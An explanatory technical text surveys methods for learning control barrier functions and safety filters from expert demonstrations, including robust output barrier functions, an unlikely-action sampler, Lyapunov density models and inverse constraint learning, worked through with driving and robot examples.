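The loss can be smaller than the number of relabelled states suggests. For the car, Lindemann and colleagues set the cut-off so that 40% of the recorded states became unsafe. If the data evenly filled a four-dimensional ball and the relabelled states were exactly the outermost 40%, the lost layer would be only 12% of the radius thick. With one variable, the loss would be 20% of the range at each end. But a cut-off chosen as a percentage always relabels that percentage of states, even if the counts hardly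 differ.

The developer gives up some of the region in exchange for a safer boundary. The 2020 construction requires that no ball around a recorded state crosses the lane line, which a developer who doesn't know where the line is cannot check. If the rule relabels the outermost recorded states as unsafe, the function must be negative at them, so it crosses zero among states that the driver occupied. This only works where the rule finds the edge of the data. Where it misses part of the edge, no negative label stops the function from staying positive beyond the data.

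This method saves a lot of computation. Finding the neighbours in the hour of driving takes about 650 million distance calculations, and the work for each grows only in proportion to the number of state variables. But the method doesn't fully avoid the exponential growth that makes a shell so demanding to compute, because Lindemann and colleagues' proof still requires a dense net of unsafe points enclosing the safe region. They suggest adding artificial points near the relabelled ones to close any holes, and estimating the net's spacing from the distances between data points, using either the maximum or an average. The proof needs the maximum, because the car can leave the safe region through the widest hole.

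The published algorithm can also impose conflicting requirements. It removes the relabelled states from the safe term of the loss but keeps their recorded actions in the rate term. With the car's settings, the function must be at most −0.05 at a relabelled state, and the driver's action there must make it rise by at least 0.06 per second. That is possible if the driver was heading back towards the middle. But if the outermost recorded states form a closed loop, as the careful driver's widest swings do on a plot of position against speed, the function would have to rise all the way round and still return to its starting value, which is impossible. The developer could drop the relabelled state-action pairs from the rate term, because they lie outside the region that remains after relabelling.

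### Allowing for a wrong model and a blurred state

The 2020 method assumed that the developer knew the dynamics exactly and that the controller knew the state. Lindemann and colleagues drop both assumptions. The developer has an approximate model $\hat F + \hat G u$, with bounds $\Delta_F$ and $\Delta_G$ on the errors in its two parts. The controller receives a measurement $y$, such as a camera image, and computes from it an estimate $\hat x$ of the state that is wrong by at most $\Delta_X$. A *robust output control barrier function* is a function $h$ for which, at every measurement, some action satisfies

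$$B(\hat x, u) = \nabla h(\hat x)\cdot(\hat F + \hat G u) + \alpha(h(\hat x)) - \|\nabla h(\hat x)\|\,(\Delta_F + \Delta_G\|u\|) \;\ge\; L_B\,\Delta_X.$$

The first two terms are the ordinary rate condition, evaluated on the model. The third subtracts the most that model errors could reduce the rate of change of $h$. On the right, $L_B$ is the Lipschitz constant of $B$ near the estimate. The true state lies within $\Delta_X$ of the estimate, so $B$ can be at most $L_B\,\Delta_X$ lower at the true state than at the estimate. If the inequality holds at the estimate, $B$ is at least zero at the true state, and the real system meets the ordinary rate condition.

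These allowances can shrink the safe set considerably. The car 0.6 m to the right of centre and sliding right at 1.2 m/s had to accelerate to the left at 2.81 m/s², just under its limit of 2.94. If the model may be wrong by $\Delta_F = 0.1$ (and $\Delta_G = 0$), the required acceleration rises to 3.07 m/s², which exceeds the limit, so this state must be removed from the safe set. Suppose a camera can also misjudge the position by 0.5 m. For a car holding a steady line, $B$ is the distance to the edge of the permitted range minus 0.1, and it must be at least 0.5. The estimated position must then be within 0.3 m of the centre, compared with 0.9 m for a perfect sensor and model.

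The conditions on the spacing of safe and unsafe points stay the same as in 2020. The condition that extends the driver's actions to states between the recordings changes to

$$L_Y\,(\epsilon + \bar\Delta_X) \;\le\; \frac{\gamma_{\text{dyn}} - b}{L_q}.$$

Here $q$ is the left side of the robust condition minus the right side, $L_q$ is how fast $q$ can change as the measurement changes, and $b$ is how much $q$ can change over time, for instance as the road bends. $L_Y$ is how fast the measurement changes with the state, and $\bar\Delta_X$ is the largest estimation error. The left side of the inequality above bounds how far any new measurement can be from a recorded one. If the recorded action satisfied the robust condition with margin $\gamma_{\text{dyn}}$ at the recorded measurement, it still satisfies the condition at the new one.

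More driving reduces $\epsilon$ but not $\bar\Delta_X$. With a perfect sensor, a developer can always meet the condition by recording more densely, as long as the margin exceeds $b$. With a poor camera, the estimation error can prevent the developer from meeting the condition, however much data they record. The developer must then improve the estimator, find a flatter function or increase the margin, and a larger margin may leave the optimization with no solution.

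### The car in CARLA

In the driving experiments, the demonstrator was a PID controller, which steers according to the current error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. It drove a left turn in the simulator with full knowledge of the state, while a separate built-in controller with a target speed of 20 km/h handled the throttle and brakes. The barrier function was a neural network with two layers of 32 and 16 neurons and four inputs: the car's speed, an internal variable of its speed controller, its sideways distance from the path and its heading error. Lindemann and colleagues had no access to the simulator's equations, so they fitted the speed model to data, used a standard bicycle model for the steering, and set both model error bounds to 0.1. They used $k = 200$ for the relabelling, margins of 0.05 for safe and unsafe states, and a margin of 0.01 for the rate condition.

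In the tests, the controller chose the smallest steering input that satisfied the robust condition. With no reference controller to follow the road, the car went straight until the barrier function required it to turn. This made the test hard, because all the steering depended on the function. The car started from rest at various distances from the path and various heading errors, on both the training course and a course that had supplied no data. For each start, Lindemann and colleagues took the car's largest distance from the path and subtracted the expert's for the same start.

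With the exact state available, one run on the new course ended in a collision, which they recorded as a difference of 2.5 and did not explain. One crash is not surprising for a small network that learned from a single turn, but a valid robust barrier function would have prevented it if the car had started inside the learned safe set and the error bounds had been correct.

For the camera tests, an 18-layer image network estimated the sideways distance from a dashboard picture, while the controller still received the other three variables exactly. The gap between the learned controller and the expert widened, as expected when only the expert has the exact sideways distance. Lindemann and colleagues set the bound on the estimation error to 0.5 for cars within 2 units of the path. Errors were larger further out, but a larger bound made it impossible to learn a feasible function. They also trained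 a function with all the error bounds set to zero, which corresponds to the 2020 method. The robust function did better on the new course.

The theorem's guarantee doesn't cover the camera results. With an estimation error of 0.5 and a rate margin of 0.01, the condition on the data requires $L_q L_Y$ to be below 0.02, so $q$ must change by less than 0.02 per unit of state. The theorem also needs $L_B$ to be at least as large as the true constant, but at test time Lindemann and colleagues set $L_B$ to $0.1 + 0.1\|u\|$ because that gave the best results. An earlier version of the paper used an error bound of 0.1 and a constant of $1 + \|u\|$. The later bound on the camera's error is five times larger, yet the controller's allowance for that error while driving, $L_B\,\Delta_X$, is half as large.

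They acknowledge that meeting every constraint in this problem is difficult. The algorithm is supposed to repeat until all the conditions hold, but in practice they stopped when the car's behaviour was satisfactory. That is a reasonable way to choose $k$ and the cut-off in a simulator, where a bad choice causes a crash that hurts nobody. These crashes also give the developer information about failures that the safe demonstrations lacked. A developer with only a real driver's recordings would have to choose both numbers without that information.

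The experiments also provide little evidence about the relabelling rule. The comparison with the 2020 method varies the error bounds, so it measures the benefit of allowing for errors. Lindemann and colleagues report one value of $k$ and one relabelled share, and do not compare the relabelled states with points sampled from a shell. The driving results show that a function trained with these labels can successfully steer a car from most of the tested starts, but they do not show how much of the drivable region was lost by relabelling 40% of the states.

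## Unsafe states from actions the demonstrator would not take (2023)

Castañeda and colleagues use the demonstrator's recorded actions to generate unsafe points. The methods described so far use those actions only in the rate term and take their unsafe points from the layout of the recorded states. For example, if a driving log shows that the driver almost never steers hard right at some point in the lane, their method simulates a hard right from there for a fraction of a second and labels the resulting state unsafe.

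They call a function trained on such labels an *in-distribution barrier function*. A filter built on it helps keep the system in states the demonstrations covered. The method needs no explicit safe set or layer of points around the data, and they apply it to systems that observe only through a camera.

### The unlikely-action sampler

The sampler has four steps:

1. Train a network on the demonstrations to predict how likely the demonstrator is to choose each action $u$ in each state $x$. This is *behaviour cloning*, and its output is a probability density $\pi(u \mid x)$.
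2. At each recorded state, draw several actions at random.
3. Keep the drawn actions whose density $\pi(u \mid x)$ is below a threshold $p$ that the developer has set.
4. Simulate one time step of each kept action and label the resulting state unsafe.

Training then proceeds with the usual three-term loss. The recorded states are the safe points and the simulated ones are the unsafe points.

Suppose the drifting driver, at the lane centre and sliding right at 0.30 m/s, hardly steers, so that the sideways acceleration follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3 m/s². The density peaks at 1.33 and falls below a threshold of 0.05 at 0.77 m/s² on either side. If the computer draws actions uniformly between −2.94 and 2.94 m/s², it keeps the roughly 74% whose density is below the threshold. With a time step of 0.05 s, these actions lead to states about 1.5 cm further right,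 with sideways speeds of 0.15 to 0.26 m/s or 0.34 to 0.45 m/s. All of these states become unsafe points, including those in which the car has slowed its drift.

The number of unsafe points depends on the length of the log and the number of draws per state, so it doesn't grow exponentially with the number of state variables as it does for a shell. Without disturbances, a system on a recorded path can leave the recorded region only by taking an action that the demonstrator did not take there, so the unsafe points only have to cover the exits that the actuators can reach. For a car with one steering input, the exits from any recorded state lie along a short curve, whether the state has four variables or forty. A gust of wind can push the car out in other directions, where the sampler puts no points.

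The form of the behaviour-cloning model also matters. Suppose a driver approaching an obstacle steers left at 1 m/s² half the time and right at 1 m/s² the other half, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each case. A single normal curve fitted to these actions has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.02. It gives a density of 0.39 to driving straight into the obstacle, which the driver never does, and only 0.24 to steering left or right at 1 m/s². No threshold can reject the collision and still accept the driver's own steering. A mixture of two normal curves, one for each direction, avoids this problem.

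### Simulating steps that nobody took

Step 4 requires a model of the system. For a camera-based system, Castañeda and colleagues learn one in a *latent state space*, where the state is a short list of numbers compressed from each image. Tabbara and Sibai (2025) describe one way to train such a model in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*. An encoder network compresses each image, a decoder learns to reconstruct the image from the compressed version, and a third part predicts the next compressed state in the form $f(x) + g(x)u$ that the safety filter needs.

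The sampler uses this model on the actions that are rarest in its training data. The form $f + gu$ helps because the effect of a large steering angle is a multiple of the effect of a small one. But the model can only learn $g$ if the demonstrator sometimes chose different actions in similar states. If the driver always steers by the same rule $u = k(x)$, the data determine only the sum $f(x) + g(x)k(x)$. Many different pairs of $f$ and $g$ then fit every recorded step perfectly. The model's predictions for a hard right turn would be arbitrary, and so would the positions of the unsafe points.

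### The idea behind it: noise-contrastive estimation

Castañeda and colleagues relate their sampler to a statistical method that Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010) proposed in *Noise-contrastive estimation* for a different purpose, fitting a probability density whose total cannot be computed, which rules out the usual methods. The method generates artificial points, called noise, from a known density $p_n$ and trains a classifier to tell the real points from the noise. As with artificial outliers in anomaly detection, the best classifier's output depends only on the ratio of the two densities, but here the aim is to recover the data density and not just one of its level sets. With equal numbers of real and noise points, an output of 0.8 where the noise density is 0.1 means that the data density there is $0.1 \times 0.8/0.2 = 0.4$.

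Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012) prove in *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* that noise-contrastive estimation finds the correct density as the sample grows, provided that the noise density is nonzero wherever the data density is. Where there is no noise, the classifier learns nothing about the data. They also advise choosing noise that resembles the data, because a classifier can separate very different noise without learning much. If the noise has the same distribution as the data, the squared error for a normalized model is twice the theoretical minimum with one noise point per data point, and 1.1 times the minimum with ten. Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvärinen (2022) showed in *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think* that the best noise distribution differs from that of the data.

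The unlikely-action sampler follows the advice to stay close to the data, since each unsafe point is one time step from a recorded state. Conditional noise-contrastive estimation, which Ceylan and Gutmann introduced in 2018, is a closer precedent. *Learning Unnormalized Statistical Models via Compositional Optimization* (2023) describes that method as generating the noise with the help of the observed data.

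The barrier loss gives a different result, however. Suppose that in some small region the safe points have total weight $S$ and the unsafe points total weight $U$. Leaving the rate term aside, the region contributes

$$S\,[\gamma_{\text{safe}} - h]_+ + U\,[h + \gamma_{\text{unsafe}}]_+ .$$

Between $-\gamma_{\text{unsafe}}$ and $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$, the loss changes at the rate $U - S$ as $h$ rises. The best value of $h$ is therefore $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$ if $S$ is larger and $-\gamma_{\text{unsafe}}$ if $U$ is larger, so it depends on which is larger but not on how much larger.

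Overlap between the two kinds of points is therefore harmful here, although it is useful for estimating a density. Gutmann and Hyvärinen can correct for noise that falls among the data because they know $p_n$ exactly. Castañeda and colleagues have no formula for the density of the states that unlikely actions lead to, and their loss has no term that could use one. If the unsafe points outweigh the safe ones in a region where the driver often went, the function becomes negative there. Drawing more actions per state raises $U$ everywhere, so the developer also has to reweight the two terms to compensate.

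### When unlikely actions are dangerous

Shell points are labeled unsafe because they are far from the data, and the sampler's unsafe points get that label because the demonstrator would probably not have gone there next. Both labels mean that a state is unfamiliar. Whether it is also dangerous depends on how the demonstrator chose actions.

The actions a demonstrator is unlikely to take best match the unsafe ones when the demonstrator acts at random and the developer discards every run that ends in a collision. Away from obstacles, the demonstrator tries every action about equally often, so with a suitable threshold no action counts as unlikely and the method generates no unsafe points. Near an obstacle, the actions that lead to a collision are missing from the remaining runs.

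Screening whole runs also accounts for momentum. Let $S(u)$ be the probability that a run avoids a collision if it continues at random after action $u$. Among the surviving runs, the density of $u$ is its original density multiplied by $S(u)/\bar S$, where $\bar S$ is the average of $S$ over all actions. An action that leaves the car unable to stop in time has $S(u) = 0$ and never appears, even if the collision would come seconds later. The unlikely-action test then finds the edge of the recoverable states, which cannot be determined from distance to the obstacle alone.

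The test errs on the side of caution. If random steering is uniform between −2.94 and 2.94 m/s², each action has an original density of 0.17. With $\bar S = 0.5$ and a threshold of 0.05, an action counts as unlikely when fewer than about 15% of the random continuations survive. A careful driver could recover from many of the states these actions lead to, so the test wrongly labels those states unsafe. The threshold must also be below 0.17, or the sampler will label states unsafe even on an empty road.

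An experienced driver makes a worse demonstrator. Suppose the driver always passes parked cars at 1.5 m. Steering 10 cm closer is harmless, but it is as rare in the log as steering into a door, so both count as unlikely. Steering further away and braking hard on a clear road are also rare. The sampler labels all the resulting states unsafe, and the learned safe set shrinks to a tube around the driver's usual behaviour. When the car is inside the tube, the filter may oppose an evasive manoeuvre because the driver never needed one.

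Much of the benefit of random driving comes from the data, so the older methods would benefit too. Random runs fill every part of the lane that is free of obstacles, so a gap in the recorded positions is probably a pothole, and methods that use a shell or count reverse neighbours would also place unsafe points there. But people can't let a real car steer at random and discard the crashes, so outside a simulator the only available demonstrations usually come from a driver with habits.

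### Two centimetres apart

The distance between an unsafe point and the recorded safe state that produced it depends on the time step. If a robot moves at 1 m/s in any direction and can change direction instantly, a step of 0.02 s puts each unsafe point 2 cm from its recorded state. If the safe and unsafe margins are both 0.1, the barrier function has to fall by 0.2 over those 2 cm, a slope of 10 per metre.

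Such a steep function makes the filter hard to tune. Where $h = 0.1$, the edge of the learned set is 1 cm away. With $\alpha(h) = h$, the filter allows $h$ to fall by at most 0.1 per second, so the robot may approach the edge at only 1 cm/s. To allow the full 1 m/s there, the constant in $\alpha$ would have to be 100 per second. The filter would then allow $h$ to fall by 10 per second, and in the 0.02 s before its next update $h$ would drop from 0.1 to −0.1, putting the robot outside the set.

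Smaller margins reduce the required slope, but the network's error must then be smaller at every point. Simulating for 0.2 s puts the unsafe points 20 cm away and reduces the required slope to 1 per metre. However, this makes the edge less precise, and a step that long can move the simulated robot past a thin obstacle to safe ground on the other side.

Robey and colleagues handled the same conflict by removing the safe label from recorded states near the shell. Here, nearly every recorded state may be within one step of unsafe points, so doing the same would remove almost all the safe labels.

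The conflict gets worse when the driver covers the same ground repeatedly. The drifting driver's recorded sideways speeds near the lane centre range from 0.25 to 0.35 m/s. Starting from 0.30 m/s with a step of 0.05 s, about 11% of the kept actions lead to a speed within that range, so these points, labelled unsafe, fall among states the driver visited on other swings. With a step of 0.02 s, the share rises to 80%. Yang and Sibai later found that such overlapping labels spoiled the learned function when the demonstrations were dense and the system had few state variables. They expect less overlap with more state variables, because the same number of recorded states is spread more thinly.

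### Navigation and driving from images

Castañeda and colleagues tested the sampler in two simulations, both of the sparser kind. In one, a robot navigated using a camera above the scene, and in the other, a vehicle drove using an onboard camera. In each, a reference controller pursued the task, and they measured the share of time the system spent in collision with and without the learned filter.

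| | Navigation, view from above | Driving, view from the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Safe demonstrations | 5,000 trajectories | 450 trajectories |
| Time step | 0.02 s | 0.05 s |
| Time in collision, reference controller alone | 46.7% | 81.0% |
| Time in collision, with the filter | 0.28% | 1.56% |

The filter reduced the time in collision by a factor of about 170 in navigation and 50 in driving, even though no one gave it a definition of a collision. The reference controllers were very bad at avoiding obstacles, which left plenty of room for improvement but also made the test demanding in one respect, because the filter had to correct them repeatedly.

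The remaining collisions are too frequent for a safety guarantee, since a valid barrier function with an accurate model would have allowed none from a start inside its safe set. In driving, 1.56% of time steps were collisions, which is one in 64, or one every 3.2 seconds on average, although they may have come in a few longer stretches. The driving task had far fewer demonstrations and a higher rate of remaining collisions, but the two tasks differ in too many other ways to attribute the higher rate to the amount of data.

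Castañeda and colleagues note that their method does not guarantee that any set is forward invariant. Robey and colleagues' theorem does not apply, because there are gaps between the unsafe points wherever the demonstrator's actions varied or the sampler happened to draw few unlikely actions. An encoder may also give two different scenes nearly the same latent state, in which case a proof about the latent state would establish little about the real obstacle.

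They also ran two simpler filters for comparison. One uses the density of the demonstrator's actions with no barrier function. The other uses an ensemble of separately trained models and treats disagreement among them as a sign that the system is in an unfamiliar state. For each filter, they totalled how much it intervened in the reference controller's actions and how much time was spent in collision. Both figures are necessary because a filter that never lets the robot move avoids every collision, and a filter that does nothing has an intervention total of zero. Total intervention doesn't distinguish a correction that prevents a crash from one that enforces a driver's habit, so a low total in these tasks is weak evidence that the learned set is large.

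Comparing the barrier function with the action-density filter tests whether the barrier function is worth training, since both start from the same model of the demonstrator. A limit on action density applies only to the current action. Kang (2022) points out in *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift* that this is not enough to keep a system in familiar states. A sequence of common actions can lead to a state where every available action is rare, just as a car can still be in its lane when it can no longer avoid leaving it.

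### Lyapunov density models

Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, had addressed this problem a year before the in-distribution barrier function, without any synthetic unsafe points. They start from the density $P(s, a)$ of state-action pairs in the data, for a system that moves in steps according to $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$. For each pair, a *Lyapunov density model* $G$ records the lowest density that the system will have to pass through later, if it acts as well as possible from then on:

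$$G(s_0, a_0) = \min_{a_1, a_2, \ldots}\ \max_{t \ge 0}\ \big[-\log P(s_t, a_t)\big].$$

A large value of $-\log P$ means a low density, so the maximum is the value at the least familiar moment of the future run, and the minimum is taken over actions to make that moment as familiar as possible. To keep the density from ever falling below $c$, the controller may use only pairs with $G(s, a) \le -\log c$. From any such pair, there is a next action that also satisfies the limit, and so on forever. These pairs therefore form an invariant set, as do the states where a barrier function is at least zero.

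The computation starts with $G = -\log P$ and repeatedly applies the update

$$G(s,a) \leftarrow \max\Big\{-\log P(s,a),\ \min_{a'} G\big(f(s,a), a'\big)\Big\}.$$

Each pass extends the lookahead by one step. If every action available at the next state has low density, the current pair gets a worse score, even if that pair is common in the data.

Kang and colleagues construct an example in which a density limit fails even though the controller plans ahead and has exact models of the data and the dynamics. An agent starts at 0 on a line of whole numbers and earns a reward for moving right. The data come from a player who went either left or right for ten steps. At the left end the player always stayed put, and at the right end the player tried one of, say, 100 actions at random. Each state-action pair on the two routes has a probability of 1/22, or 4.5%, except at the right end, where no action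 has more than 0.045%. For a controller that plans ten steps ahead with a limit of 4.5%, moving right meets the limit at every planned step and earns more reward. After the first step there is no recorded way back, so the agent reaches the right end, where no action meets the limit. The Lyapunov density model rules out the first step to the right. A longer planning horizon would also solve this example, but for any horizon there is a data set on which the controller fails.

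The demonstrator also affects how much of the data region can be made invariant. Kang and colleagues show this with a system of two state variables that spirals away from the origin without control. When the data came from random actions centred on zero, the invariant set at a high density level was tiny, because staying near the origin requires actions that were rare in the data. When the data came from a noisy stabilizing controller, most of the high-density region was invariant. Robey and colleagues likewise advise experts to show how to move away from danger.

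The guarantee weakens when networks approximate $P$ and $G$, with an error bound that grows with the fitting error and with how much the density can rise along a run. Kang and colleagues prove the bound for a version of the update that usually includes a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1, which makes the guaranteed density decay over time. Ignoring the other errors, a limit of 0.1 with $\gamma = 0.99$ guarantees a density of only about 0.002 after 100 steps. A learned $G$ can also be too low for actions outside the data, so their practical algorithm adds a term to counteract this. Even without synthetic unsafe states, the method still needs a way to score unfamiliar actions.

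The experiments used a one-legged hopping robot, a lunar lander and a simulated patient whose blood glucose the controller had to regulate. In each task, the controller planned with a learned model, constrained by a Lyapunov density model, a plain density limit, a limit on disagreement within an ensemble, or nothing. The plain density and ensemble limits did better than no constraint, and the Lyapunov density model earned the highest reward in all three tasks. Results are medians over five random seeds, with the best threshold chosen separately for each method. Choosing a threshold required trying a range of them on the task and seeing which ones failed.

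The hopping robot fell over with a loose threshold, hopped to its target with a moderate one, and stood still with a strict one. Standing still is very familiar behaviour, but it is useless for the task. A single Lyapunov density model covers every threshold, so the developer can adjust the threshold after training. In the method of Castañeda and colleagues, the threshold determines which states are labelled unsafe, so changing it means generating new labels and refitting the barrier function.

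Unlike most researchers working on barrier functions, Kang and colleagues want to keep learned models and controllers where their predictions are reliable, and they describe physical safety as a separate goal. They count falls and dangerous glucose levels only as a proxy for leaving the data, which works because the data contain few failures. Castañeda and colleagues require all the demonstrations to be safe so that they can use staying near the data as a substitute for physical safety, and their collision figures measure how well that substitution worked in two simulated tasks. *Latent Policy Barrier*, a later paper on robots that learn from camera images, makes a similar substitution by treating the compressed images of expert demonstrations as an implicit barrier between safe, familiar states and unsafe, unfamiliar ones.

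## Unsafe labels from what the expert avoided (2018 to 2025)

The unlikely-action sampler gives the same label to dangerous actions and merely unusual ones. Knowing the driver's goal often makes it possible to tell them apart. If a driver takes the long way home every evening although a shorter street leads there, something is probably wrong with the shorter street. But if the driver never uses a street that leads nowhere useful, that is no evidence that anything is wrong with it.

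### Cheaper routes

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, turned this reasoning into a way of generating unsafe examples. The developer must know the dynamics, the limits on the controls, the start and goal of each run, and the cost that the expert was minimising, such as path length. Only the constraint is unknown. Suppose the expert's run $\xi^*$ is the cheapest that satisfies every constraint. Any cheaper run between the same start and goal must then break the unknown constraint, since the expert would otherwise have taken it. The unsafe runs are

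$$\{\,\xi \;:\; c(\xi) < c(\xi^*),\ \ \xi \text{ obeys the dynamics, the control limits, and the start and goal}\,\}.$$

Suppose a driver steers around a pothole in the middle of the lane. The car's sideways position is 0 m at 10 m before the pothole, 0.5 m beside it, and 0 m at 10 m after it. Let the cost be the sum of the squared sideways moves, which is $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$. If the two ends stayed the same and the middle position were $y$, the cost would be $2y^2$, which is below 0.5 whenever $y$ is between −0.5 and 0.5. The two ends are known to be safe, so the middle positions must be the unsafe ones, and we can label the whole 1 m wide strip unsafe from one swerve.

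A driver who goes straight ahead on an empty road has a cost of zero. No run can have a lower cost, so the example yields no unsafe labels, whereas the unlikely-action sampler would label every unusual steering angle as unsafe.

Real runs have hundreds of points, so a computer can't list all the lower-cost runs. Chou and colleagues sample them with a procedure called hit-and-run, which treats each run as a single point in the space of all runs. Starting from the expert's run, it picks a random direction, finds the segment along it where the cost is below the expert's, jumps to a random point on that segment, and repeats. As the number of samples grows, they spread evenly over the set of lower-cost runs. If the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic, that set is an ellipsoid and the ends of each segment come from a quadratic equation. Otherwise the computer has to search for the ends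 and needs more samples to cover the set.

### Which state was the unsafe one

A cheaper run is unsafe somewhere, but it does not show where. Chou and colleagues divide the space into cells and give each cell $z$ an unknown value $O(z)$, which is 1 if the cell is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The data then become constraints on these values:

$$\sum_{z \text{ on a demonstration}} O(z) = 0, \qquad \sum_{z \text{ on a cheaper run}} O(z) \ge 1.$$

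An integer program finds values that satisfy all the conditions. To test whether a cell must be unsafe, the developer forces it to be safe and reruns the program. If no solution exists, the cell is unsafe in every possible explanation of the data.

A long trajectory with a lower cost than the demonstration gives little information about which cells are unsafe. If it crosses 20 cells of unknown status, it rules out only the case in which all 20 are safe, one of about a million combinations. Chou and colleagues therefore also change a single point of the demonstration and keep the rest fixed. Only the changed point can then be unsafe, which halves the number of remaining combinations.

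They count the explanations exactly in an example with a 25-cell grid, where a U-shaped group of cells is unsafe and the expert minimises path length. Before any demonstration, there are $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, possible unsafe sets.

| Demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible unsafe sets, from safe cells alone | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Possible unsafe sets, with cheaper runs added | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

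The last three sets differ in only two cells, at least one of which must be unsafe. For any start and goal, no lower-cost route passes through just one of the two, so more demonstrations would not show which cell is unsafe or whether both are.

Chou and colleagues prove a more general limit. If the system moves at most $\Delta x$ between recorded states, only an outer layer of the unsafe set, $\Delta x$ thick, can be shown to be unsafe. A state can be shown to be unsafe only if the states just before and after it are known to be safe, so it must lie within $\Delta x$ of a safe state. For a car at 30 m/s, the layer is up to 3 m thick at ten records a second and up to 30 cm thick at a hundred. This limit is acceptable for a safety filter, because a car cannot get to the middle of an obstacle without crossing its edge.

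Parts of the unsafe region's edge can still go unidentified. When the cost is path length, no shorter route crosses only one cell along a long straight wall, so none of the wall's cells can be labeled unsafe with certainty.

Momentum also makes the labels less accurate. A car often has only one way to get from one recorded state to the one two steps later, so the computer can't move just the point between them and has to replace a longer stretch of the run. In an experiment with a car that can only steer, some of the runs that beat the expert's on the task objective passed through both the obstacle and an area that no demonstration had covered, and the program marked safe cells beside the obstacle as unsafe. The theorem allows this, because it guarantees only that each cell marked as certainly unsafe is no farther from a truly unsafe one than the system could travel during the longest replaced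 stretch. The longest run in that experiment lasted 14.1 seconds. A car at 30 m/s covers more than 400 m in that time, so on a motorway the guarantee would be nearly useless.

### Careful drivers overpay

The inference depends on the expert being close to optimal, which a careful driver usually isn't. Suppose the pothole extends 0.3 m to either side of the centre and the driver leaves 0.2 m of clearance. The lowest-cost safe route has a cost of $2 \times 0.3^2 = 0.18$, while the driver's route has a cost of 0.5. The method labels everything out to 0.5 m as unsafe, including the clearance.

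Chou and colleagues allow for a suboptimal expert when the developer knows that the expert's cost is at most $1 + \beta$ times the best possible. Only runs with a cost below $c(\xi^*)/(1+\beta)$ are then certain to be unsafe. For $\beta = 0.1$, the strip beside the pothole shrinks from 0.5 m to 0.48 m. Shrinking it to the true 0.3 m takes a $\beta$ of about 1.8, which a developer could choose only by knowing the pothole's width. Setting $\beta$ high everywhere as a precaution discards most of the labels.

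For human demonstrations, Chou and colleagues replaced the hard cut-off with a probability. Drivers in a simulator steered around a box and between trees. Any run with a cost below 90% of the human's was treated as certainly unsafe. Between 90% and 100%, the probability fell linearly from one to zero, so a run with a 5% lower cost counted as unsafe with probability one half. The recovered constraint had the highest error of all their experiments, which they expected because some of the labels must have been wrong.

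Chou and colleagues call the grid the method's largest shortcoming. With ten cells per variable, two variables need 100 cells and six need a million. The method works best when the developer can name one quantity that the constraint depends on. In one test, a robot crosses hilly ground and slips where the slope is too steep. Given the slope as its only variable, the program recovered the limit of 0.05 exactly from a single demonstration. For tailgating, the variable might be the time gap to the car ahead. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) continues this line of work and includes a collision-avoidance constraint learned for a quadcopter.

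### A controller that shows what the expert passed over

Developers can routinely build a controller that drives to a driver's destination, even though the cost function the driver minimises is hard to write down. In *inverse constraint learning*, a developer runs such a controller and treats the places where it goes but the expert doesn't as evidence of a constraint. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* describes the usual procedure as alternating between training a policy under the current constraint and relearning the constraint, until the policy reproduces the demonstrations.

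Kim and colleagues gave the procedure a widely used form in 2023, as a game between two players. Write $J(\pi, f)$ for the total of a quantity $f$ along a run of policy $\pi$. In round $n$ the policy player earns as much reward $r$ as the current constraint $\hat c$ permits, with a small budget $b$ for violations:

$$\pi_n = \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi, r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi, \hat c) \le b.$$

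The constraint player then picks the function that costs the policies so far as much as possible and the expert as little as possible:

$$\hat c = \arg\max_{c}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\pi_i, c) - J(\pi_E, c).$$

With several tasks, the second formula also averages over them. The sum over earlier rounds matters because once the constraint keeps the policy out of a region, new runs contain no states from it, and a classifier trained only on those runs may stop rejecting it. *Learning General Continuous Constraint from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) calls this constraint forgetting and says it partly explains an earlier method's trouble with complex constraints.

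Yang and Sibai use this game to make labels for a barrier function. They replace the reward-seeking policy with a reference controller behind a filter, which saves them a round of reinforcement learning at every step. Besides the expert's runs they need the dynamics and a reference controller that achieves the task, though not necessarily safely. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Start with a constraint function $\hat c$ that permits every state.
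2. In simulation, run the reference controller from many starting states, behind a filter that keeps it out of states where $\hat c$ exceeds a threshold $\delta$. Store the states it visits.
3. Train $\hat c$ to separate these states from the expert's, with high values for the controller's and low values for the expert's.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds.
5. Run the reference controller again, now without a filter. Label each state it visits unsafe if $\hat c$ exceeds $\delta$ there, and safe otherwise.
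6. Fit the barrier function to these labels.

In the first round the filter permits everything, so the reference controller drives straight down the middle of the lane and hits the pothole. The driver also keeps to the middle except beside the pothole, so the classifier can separate the two there, and it marks a strip as unsafe. In the next round the filter pushes the controller to the edge of that strip, perhaps 0.2 m from the centre. The controller still hits the pothole, in a place where the driver never goes, so the strip widens again. The strip stops widening when the controller passes about 0.5 m from the centre, as the driver does. The constraint now includes the driver's 0.2 m of clearance, as it did with the lower-cost runs.

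The controller drives through the pothole several times along the way, so step 2 has to take place in simulation. But nobody has to label the pothole as unsafe in the simulator.

Steinwart and colleagues had shown that a classifier trained on real and artificial points finds where one density exceeds a multiple of the other. The same reasoning applies here, but the artificial points come from a controller trying to do the job instead of from a range that the developer guessed, so they fall where the system would go if nothing stopped it. If the classifier outputs the probability that a state came from the controller, and the controller and expert supply equal numbers of states, a threshold of 0.6 marks the states that the controller visits more than 1.5 times as often as the expert.

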